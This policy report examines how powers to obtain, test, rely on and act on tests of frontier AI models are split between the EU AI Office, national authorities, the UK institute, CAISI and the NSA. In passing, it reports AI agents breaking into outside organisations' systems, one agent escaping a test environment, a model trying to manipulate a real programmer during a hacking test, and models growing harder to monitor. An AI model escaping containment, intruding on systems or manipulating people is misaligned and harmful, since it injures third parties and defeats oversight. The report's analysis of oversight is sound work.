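# Dividing AI model testing authority between national institutes and supranational regulators

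## What testing authority consists of and who holds it

When a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI prepares to release a new AI model, several public bodies may test it, each with a different legal basis. The models concerned are general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. A test before release is called a pre-deployment evaluation. It measures what the model can do (for example, whether it can break into a computer network), how well its safeguards work, or how it behaves.

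A national institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually without the power to regulate them. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. A supranational regulator draws its powers from a union of states and can bind companies directly in all of them. The European Commission has this role for AI models, and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act through its AI Office. Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies now test models too, most prominently the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose traditional work is code-breaking and electronic spying.

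Most of these bodies had a way to test Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic, which began in 2024, continued under updated terms. A White House executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, let developers voluntarily give the federal government their most capable models for up to 30 days before outside partners received them. The UK institute has typically tested models before release, but Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this time the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly relies on Politico's unnamed sources for the request, though a senior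 US official also defended the practice to Politico as standing policy. The EU's AI Office gained the power to run its own evaluations on 2 August, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

### Four powers

Testing authority consists of the powers to obtain a model, to examine it, to rely on another body's examination, and to act on the findings. A body can hold some of these powers without the others.

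A testing body can obtain a model through legal powers or with the developer's consent. The AI Office has the legal power to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A body without such a power depends on what the developer will give, and when. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, is available only to approved organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access in September 2026, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It still could not use the newer version 5.1, Nieuws.nl reported in *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Bodies also obtain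 models through one another. British counterparts of the NSA said they could use an earlier Mythos model through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

Examining a model takes staff, computing power and a view of what to look for. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller, and cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain that the EU build up to at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In the United States, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to attack top models in search of weaknesses. That claim is hard to reconcile with NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reports that CAISI had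 completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Martino Lena points to a limit that more staff would not remove. Somebody has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and developers now make many of these choices by their own criteria without having to disclose them as choices. An examiner that adopts the developer's criteria may miss whatever they leave out.

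An authority can avoid repeating another body's test by relying on its result, but it needs details of how the test was done. Reliance means using another authority's assessment as evidence while keeping one's own decision. It differs from mutual recognition, a binding arrangement in which authorities accept each other's assessments instead of repeating them. To rely on an American result, an official in Brussels would need to know which version of the model was tested, with which safeguards switched on and on what tasks. Much of this is now secret. The June order calls for a classified benchmarking process, and the agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. CAISI's findings may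 also go unpublished. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) concerns reports that the centre was instructed to stop publishing them.

Acting on the findings means ordering changes, restricting a release or imposing a fine. The AI Office can do all of these. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). CAISI has no comparable power, and NIST describes its agreements as a way to encourage voluntary product improvements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that on 12 June the federal government issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic then withdrew both models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*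 (2026) traces the directive to the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI. The department could therefore use export control law to restrict a release, although its testing centre had no power to do so.

Governments can also influence a release without any formal power over it. The June order does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of models, but that same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, as Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. According to Quartz (2026), a White House official has since said that decisions on timing and scope rest entirely with the companies. VandeHei writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled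 back several models", but he names neither the models nor his sources. The GPT-5.6 episode is better evidence, because a named executive described the arrangement to his staff. It shows that a request from the US government can narrow a release. It is still unclear whether a company could refuse such a request without penalty.

### Vertical and horizontal overlap

Two authorities overlap vertically when one's territory contains the other's, as with the EU and a member state, or the US federal government and California. They overlap horizontally when neither stands above the other, as with the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, or two agencies of one government.

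The distinction matters because it determines who can settle a dispute. In a vertical overlap, the larger unit's law can settle it, either by giving one authority exclusive competence to supervise a given matter or by displacing the smaller unit's law altogether, which is called preemption in the United States. Countries have no common superior and must bargain, as the September request about the UK institute illustrates. When agencies of one government disagree, the head of government can choose between them, although the choice may come late or stay unclear.

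American agencies competed over testing authority in 2026. In April the NSA and CAISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). In May the Commerce Department presented CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact for testing. That month Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and Commerce disagreed over who should evaluate models. The June order let the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", the class that the 30-day access scheme applies to. Commerce has a consulting role in designing the scheme, but the order does not list it among those the director consults about a particular model.

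When US federal law displaces a state's AI law, which is called preemption, a national government overrides one of its own states, and no supranational body is involved. Preemption is therefore only an analogy for how the Commission and the EU's member states divide work. The analogy is useful because both systems must decide how much a smaller unit may add to the larger unit's rules. It fails on security, which matters because much model testing concerns hacking and weapons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, while in the United States it is the federal government's responsibility.

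### Who holds which power

The table sets out the position in December 2026. It gives formal powers and notes practice where the two diverge.

| Body | Obtain a model | Examine it | Rely on another's examination | Act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Office) | Can demand access, including to source code | Yes, itself or through appointed experts | Can draw on outside experts and developers' own test records | Can require risk reduction, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine |
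| EU national authorities | No general power over models; can turn to the AI Office for model information | Check AI systems on the market, rather than the general-purpose models inside them | Depend largely on the AI Office for findings about models | Can act against AI systems that break the rules |
| ENISA | By negotiation with developers | Yes, for the ability to find software flaws | Optional | No power over developers |
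| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement; US officials have asked developers to delay sharing | Yes | Optional | No regulatory power |
| CAISI | By agreement, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Yes, with evaluators from other agencies | Optional | None of its own; findings feed voluntary changes |
| US National Security Agency | By consent, for up to 30 days under the June order | Yes, against classified benchmarks | Consults CISA and White House offices | Designates covered models; no licensing power, but reports of informal pressure |
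| US states | No routine access | No; Illinois requires an outside evaluator | Illinois draws on that evaluator, California and New York on developers' disclosures | Enforce their own statutes |

Only the AI Office holds all four powers in law, and so far it has used the mildest, the power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about safety incidents, and an open letter from civil society groups urged it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

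NSA testing is partly voluntary and partly compulsory. Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they cannot opt out of the assessment that decides whether it counts as "covered" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency's deputy director has said that it wants access to all models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Duplication, forum shopping and coverage gaps

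Divided authority can go wrong in three ways, and any division of the work has to answer for each of them.

Duplication occurs when a second body repeats a test whose result it could have taken from the first. Two tests of the same model are often not duplicates. CAISI frequently receives versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which show what the underlying model can do, whereas a test of the public version shows what an ordinary user can get out of it. True duplication takes up the developer's staff time, occupies scarce evaluators and may delay a release. The delay depends heavily on the order of testing. Three bodies that each need 30 days will take 30 days in total if they test at the same time and 90 if they test one after another, so a rule that American testers go first can add more delay than the extra tests themselves.

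Duplication can also be useful because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes, especially where nobody else can check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party equipped to find errors. Repeating the test independently would partly answer that objection. Repetition is wasteful when the second body tests the same version with the same methods under the same conditions, and had good reason to trust the earlier result.

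Forum shopping is when a company chooses the authority, place or assessor it expects to be most lenient or quickest. The company must have a real choice and make it for that reason. If Kelly's account is right, the UK institute's loss of access in September was not forum shopping, because the request came from the White House. Launching in one country before another counts only if there is some sign that softer or faster scrutiny drew the company there. The opportunity for forum shopping is clearer when a developer hires its own evaluator, because it can compare evaluators before committing to one.

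A coverage gap is a model, risk or stage of development that no authority is both entitled and able to test. If one body lacks access, there may be no gap, because another body may be able to run the test. In August 2026 the White House told developers that its voluntary programme would exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Any institute can download such a model after release, so the exclusion matters most before release, when a test could still influence whether the developer publishes the parameters. A gap can also concern a risk. The American programme's tests measure hacking capabilities, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, whereas the EU's code of practice also covers large-scale manipulation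 and threats to fundamental rights. A model could go through the American programme without anyone there testing it for either.

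## How EU law divides model testing between the Commission and member states

Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. A general-purpose model is the trained software itself, and a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot with its own interface and filters or a program that scores loan applications. This division is hard to maintain in practice because a fault in a product often comes from the underlying model, and a national authority that finds the fault may lack the power to trace it.

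### The procedure for models

activeMind.legal's *Article 88* reproduces the basic rule. The Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to its AI Office. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, sets out the individual powers.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider (the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market) for the technical documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for any further information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

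Under Article 92, the AI Office may conduct an evaluation, in which it examines the model itself, for either of two reasons. It may check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a large-scale risk from the most capable models, without requesting information first. In both cases the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, but it does not need the Board's consent.

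Article 55 requires companies whose models carry systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, partly by evaluating their own models, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. The Commission's own power to test models comes from Article 92.

An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt a systemic-risk evaluation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* reproduces a rule that an alert also needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which would mean 31 votes on a panel of 60. The Commission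 may act on an alert but does not have to, and it can open a systemic-risk evaluation without one.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it choose members of the scientific panel directly, draw on a standing list or use ordinary procurement. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have been hard to apply because qualified evaluators are scarce. The regulation reserves no place for member states' own testing bodies.

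Under the same regulation, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (trained parameters) and the computers that host it. Evaluators can ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it, and to have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require it to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' work. Otherwise, a developer could learn which tasks the evaluators used and prepare its next model for them.

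*Article 93* lists the measures that the Commission can request:

- compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

A provider that fails to comply with a "request" under the article faces a fine. The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, so the Commission must evaluate a model before it can make an unwilling provider reduce such a risk. If the provider is willing, the Commission can take a shorter route and make binding any commitments the provider offers during a structured dialogue. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation. Read literally, the article has the odd result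 that the Commission could request a model's withdrawal without testing it, but would have to test it before requesting a smaller repair. A provider would probably contest such a withdrawal as disproportionate, so in practice the Commission would want an evaluation to support either step.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage determines the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaching the Act, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the article contains no such tier. If refusal carried a lower fine, a company might find it cheaper to refuse an evaluation than to risk what the evaluation could reveal.

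The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What national authorities keep

National market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on the market. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note by the European Parliament's research service. They have no such powers over general-purpose models, so they have to involve the AI Office when a product's problem seems to lie in the model.

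If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot obtain information about the model, *Article 75* lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. High-risk systems face stricter requirements because of what people use them for, such as hiring or credit scoring. The authority must already have made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This procedure does not give the authority a right to test the model.

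An authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, including the power to evaluate it. Article 88 allows this where it is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its tasks, but sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. Article 75 also covers general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, that customers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. When authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, they must cooperate with the AI Office on the evaluation and inform the Board and the other national authorities.

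The AI Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A stand-alone system that reaches the market before the 2027 date has to meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Until the obligations start, national authorities will have few investigations of high-risk systems in which they could ask for information about a model.

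### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the Commission

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments formally known as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has given the Commission part of the national authorities' work. The new division has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Commission's enforcement powers over models began on the same day.

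The AI Office now has exclusive competence over an AI system if the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both the system and its underlying model. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Omnibus justifies the change on grounds of coherence, since the Commission already supervises the models.

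National authorities keep some systems even when the model and the product come from the same company:

- AI related to products under EU product law, such as medical devices
- AI in critical infrastructure
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where the Act assigns them a specialised supervisor
- AI for the administration of justice.

The Omnibus's main explanation for these exceptions is that such sectors already have specialised supervision. The exceptions appear only in the clause on systems and models from the same provider. The clause on very large platforms and search engines has no exceptions.

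The AI Office has authority over providers. It has authority over a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If a company uses another firm's chatbot, national authorities therefore still supervise the company's own conduct, while the AI Office supervises the chatbot's maker.

The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including remote and on-site inspections, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* also lists binding commitments, fines and periodic penalty payments. Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable power to inspect a developer's premises when the subject is a model. The AI Office can therefore use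 on-site inspections to investigate a developer's chatbot but not the model inside it, although its right to demand access to the hosting infrastructure narrows the difference.

National authorities must still assist with inspections on their territory. Before the AI Office restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on a national market, it must notify the relevant authority there. It must also pass on reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authority in the provider's home member state. An authority that suspects an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to tell the authority whether it will act and, if not, why.

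The Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for examining some AI systems, but not models, before sale. Certain high-risk systems need a conformity assessment by an outside body before they can go on the market. When such a system falls under the AI Office, the Commission must arrange the assessment but must entrust it to notified bodies, which are independent assessors that national authorities designate. The provider pays the notified body directly. If a body does the work badly, the Commission can take the task away at once.

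### One model and two products

Suppose a company develops a model and sells a chatbot that runs on it. A bank licenses the same model and uses it to build a program that scores loan applicants. The model rates people with foreign names as less reliable, and this flaw shows up in both products.

The AI Office can investigate the chatbot and the model together because both come from the same provider. Without needing another authority's agreement, it can inspect the company, demand documents about the model and, if the company's response is insufficient, evaluate the model.

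The bank's program falls to a national authority because the bank and the model's developer are separate companies. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, and Springlex's *Article 74 Market surveillance and control of AI systems* shows that the national financial supervisor oversees high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions sell or use. The supervisor can examine the program and act against the bank, but it cannot make the developer give it access to the model. If it tries and fails to get information itself, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to respond. It can also ask the Commission to evaluate the model.

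The bank can also complain to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build systems on another company's model can complain that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. Only the Commission can require a change to the model itself, so if the financial supervisor acts alone, it may remove the bank's program while the flaw remains in every other product built on the same model.

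Small changes to the example lead to a different supervisor:

| Case | Who supervises | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model | AI Office | Exclusive competence over models |
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | Same provider for model and system |
| The bank's staff use that chatbot to draft letters | AI Office for the developer, a national authority for the bank | The bank is only a deployer |
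| The bank builds a loan program on the developer's model | National financial supervisor | Different providers, and a high-risk financial use |
| The bank builds the loan program on a model of its own | National financial supervisor for the program, AI Office for the model | The exception for financial institutions |

As the last case shows, a bank that trained its own model would shift supervision of its loan program from the national supervisor to the AI Office if there were no finance exception.

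### Overlap inside the Commission

Two parts of the Commission can supervise the same provider's chatbot separately, even though exclusive competence prevents a national authority and the AI Office from doing so. A chatbot such as ChatGPT comes under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office then supervises the model and the chatbot, while the Commission services that enforce the Digital Services Act supervise the designated service.

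The preamble to the Omnibus proposes that the assessment of the AI system start with the duties that the Digital Services Act already imposes, under which the company assesses the risks of its service, takes measures against them and submits to an audit. The platform enforcers could ask the AI Office for its opinion on any risk assessment under the AI Act, and the AI Office would keep the power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

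Sharing evidence is harder because, according to the preamble, the authorities may use information from proceedings under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company has reason to refuse, since by Christoph's account the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for models. If it refuses, two teams in the same institution might have to ask it for the same test records. The preamble guides how the law is interpreted but is not binding as the articles are, so the strength of this barrier may depend on how the Commission and the courts read it. Fines are easier to coordinate, because each authority must take account of any final penalty that another has imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

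### Whether the Commission can test a model before release

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act is less clear, because Article 92 refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not say when the Commission may evaluate it. Article 2(8), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The preamble, as artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes it, repeats the exclusion for product-oriented research and testing. According to a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model's provider comes within the Act only by placing the model on the EU market, either on its own or inside a product. On that reading, the AI Office has no right to examine a model that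 is still in development.

Some duties nevertheless begin earlier. A provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will be among the most advanced, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. EUbusiness, reporting on the Commission's 2025 guidelines, says companies must notify the AI Office "without delay" of models that will fall into the systemic-risk class. The Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that most of these companies use to show they comply, requires signatories to assess a model's systemic risks and write a report on them before release. These duties can coexist with Article 2(8) if the exclusion means that the Act does not regulate how a developer conducts its own tests. The AI Office learns through these duties that a model is coming and what the developer thinks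 of its risks, but they do not clearly entitle the office to test the model.

The best argument that the Commission can act before a model's release comes from its implementing regulation, which allows interim measures in urgent cases, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Such measures require a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has infringed the Act. Failing to notify the Commission of a model in development might count as such an infringement, since that duty applies before release.

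A developer could challenge such an order by arguing that the regulation goes further than the Act allows. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act, which authorise the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A ban on releasing a model is arguably neither. An implementing regulation also cannot extend the Act it implements, so it could not override Article 2(8). The power to block a release therefore has a weaker legal basis than the power to withdraw a model already on sale.

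A developer's internal use of its own model complicates the matter further. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external. Training and improving a model would then fall outside the Act only until the company's own staff started using it. This reading would matter a great deal for models that a company uses for months without selling. It is harder to reconcile with the guide's interpretation that a model's provider comes within the Act only through the EU market.

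The Commission can clearly examine a model once it is on the EU market, but its power to do so earlier is doubtful. The voluntary American arrangement is nearly the reverse. The AI Office can test an existing model to learn about its successor, though the results may be a poor guide if the successor is much more capable.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

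Informal talks have continued alongside the formal requests. The Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when talks are not enough. It applied this approach to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, after AI agents from both companies had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Uuk, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The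 Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

These questions may lead to an evaluation. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office will have met Article 92's condition for testing compliance. It could also open a systemic-risk evaluation without waiting for the answers.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found experts who questioned how far the Commission's powers extend. Article 2(8) excludes testing done before a model is placed on the market, and at least one of the agents escaped from a test environment. If that agent's model was not yet on the market, its developer could argue that the exclusion applies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape does not obviously count as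 such a test. The answer may depend on whether the particular version was available in the EU. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which versions were.

Staffing also limits how quickly the AI Office can move from questioning providers to testing their models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each provider that received a request in August, although only some of those companies make systemic-risk models. An evaluation with employee-level access would take much more work than reading a company's answers. The Omnibus has also given the AI Office a large class of systems to supervise. Its preamble calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. Outside experts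 can fill part of the gap if the Commission finds enough who are sufficiently independent of the developers.

Staff shortages also limit how far the AI Office can check what companies tell it. The most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, as the open letter from civil society groups argued. According to Uuk, its signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including companies' evaluation results and their use of computing power. Article 92 legally allows the Commission to do this for a model on the market, but by early December it had not announced an evaluation.

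Member states have been slow to set up their part of the system. They had to designate their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only 8 of the 27, Marcelin found. The count may understate progress, since a country could have chosen an authority without yet appearing on the list, and more countries may have followed since March. The delay matters because a national authority must go through its country's contact point to ask the AI Office to investigate a system under the office's exclusive competence. In a country without a contact point, an authority that finds a fault in a developer's chatbot cannot act against the developer itself and has no formal route under the Act to ask the AI Office to do so.

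## How public bodies get models by agreement

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models before release under agreements with developers, since no law entitles them to access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also depends on agreements, even though the European Commission can compel access to models already on the EU market. An agreement can cover a model still in development, where the Commission's powers under Article 92 are doubtful. But the developer decides whether to take part, which model to hand over and when.

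### What CAISI and the UK institute receive

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with CAISI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The government could therefore change the purpose of the testing without going to Congress. The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST's announcement mentions neither a minimum testing period nor a penalty for withholding a model.

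Under a standing agreement, the two sides don't have to negotiate access to each model, but the developer still chooses what to submit. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic commits to giving "designated government partners" early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, assigning technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators, and contributing computing power. Anthropic has to judge which models qualify for early access, so if it underestimates a model, the testers who could have corrected the mistake may never receive it.

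Testers may need more than one version of a model. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but gave strong safeguards to Fable, which is for general use, and fewer to Mythos, which is for selected partners. Testers would therefore use Mythos to measure the shared model's hacking ability and Fable to test the safeguards. Anthropic has promised government testers both its models and their safeguards. The UK institute, AISI, says it tests hacking ability with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet.

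Testing a model without safeguards can harm outsiders. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026, and its investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5, running without safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, three days after the exercise began. A developer has good reason to ask how securely a public body can run a model before handing over a version without safeguards, and an agreement gives the developer a chance to set conditions.

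The time for testing varies. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release on 9 June. The company does not say how many of those hours came from public bodies.

Who sees the results also depends on the tester. Evaluators from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Developers use the findings to improve their products. AISI has published some of its results, including those of its hacking tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. Anthropic itself announced that CAISI's researchers agreed Fable's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".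 Developers have an interest in passing on favourable findings, and outsiders cannot judge this one without knowing what CAISI tried.

If a developer refuses, neither CAISI nor AISI can compel it to hand over the model. They can wait for the public release and test the model as any customer could, but by then the safeguards are on and any finding comes too late to delay the release. With a restricted model such as Mythos 5, they need the developer's approval even for this.

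### The June order and the August framework

The White House order of 2 June 2026 created another voluntary route, for models with advanced hacking abilities. It has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
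4. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners receive the model early.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the 30 days as the period before a model's release, but the order counts them back from the model's release to trusted partners. The wait before public release may be longer, because partners can use the model for some time before everyone else gets it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply with the order.

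The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the threshold is classified. If a developer outside the United States submits a model to an American spy agency, its own government may also object. The order rules out compulsory licensing, so developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule. Ropes & Gray nevertheless expects that the voluntary terms could become standard practice, with informal pressure on companies that stay out while their competitors take part.

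The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a framework for this process, and on 3 August a White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the text on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

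Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people briefed at the August meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day later that the White House might extend the framework to open models.

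Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. The government learns more about what users will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to fix any problems the testers find, especially if the fix requires more training.

The White House has withheld the text even though the order does not classify it. The official who spoke to Axios said the government did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies on 1 September for the framework, the participants' names and the terms on which they take part. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 15 September, *Secret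 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government had since given Protect Democracy 132 pages of records with nearly everything blacked out. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

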